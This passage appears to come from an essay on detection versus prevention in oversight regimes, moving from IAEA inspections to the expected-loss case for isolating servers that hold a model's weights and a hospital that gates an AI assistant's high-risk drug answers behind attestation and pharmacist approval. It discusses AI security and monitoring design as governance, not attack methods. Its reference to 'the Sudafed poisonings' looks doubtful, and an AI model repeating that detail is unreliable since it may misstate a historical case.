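Detection is still useful despite these objections. A state that has to break a treaty openly gives its rivals time to respond, and a company that is caught once may lose every other customer. The IAEA saw part of its purpose as making the risk of detection high enough that a state set on building a bomb would rather leave the treaty than cheat in secret. Leaving openly warns other states, but the warning helps only if someone is able and willing to act on it.

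### Harm that comes before the inspection

A penalty doesn't undo the harm. Prosecuting someone for the Sudafed poisonings didn't bring back the people who died. If the harm is severe and permanent, even a very good deterrent may leave too much risk.

Suppose the threat of discovery reduces the chance of someone stealing a model's weights to 1% a year, and a theft would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is still $100 million a year. Spending $30 million a year to isolate the servers would be worth it if that halved the remaining risk, because the expected saving would be $50 million a year. The same isolation wouldn't be worth it for a model whose theft would do $100 million of damage, because the expected saving would be only $500,000 a year.

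Estimating the damage is the hard part. A developer may count only its own lost sales, while most of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people who never did business with the developer. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore choose too little prevention, even if it calculates those losses correctly.

Many cases need prevention at some points and only later detection at others. Reloading the original weights doesn't undo a dose that a nurse has already given. A hospital could therefore let an AI assistant answer routine questions under weekly checks, but require a valid attestation report and a pharmacist's approval for the few drugs where one wrong dose is fatal.
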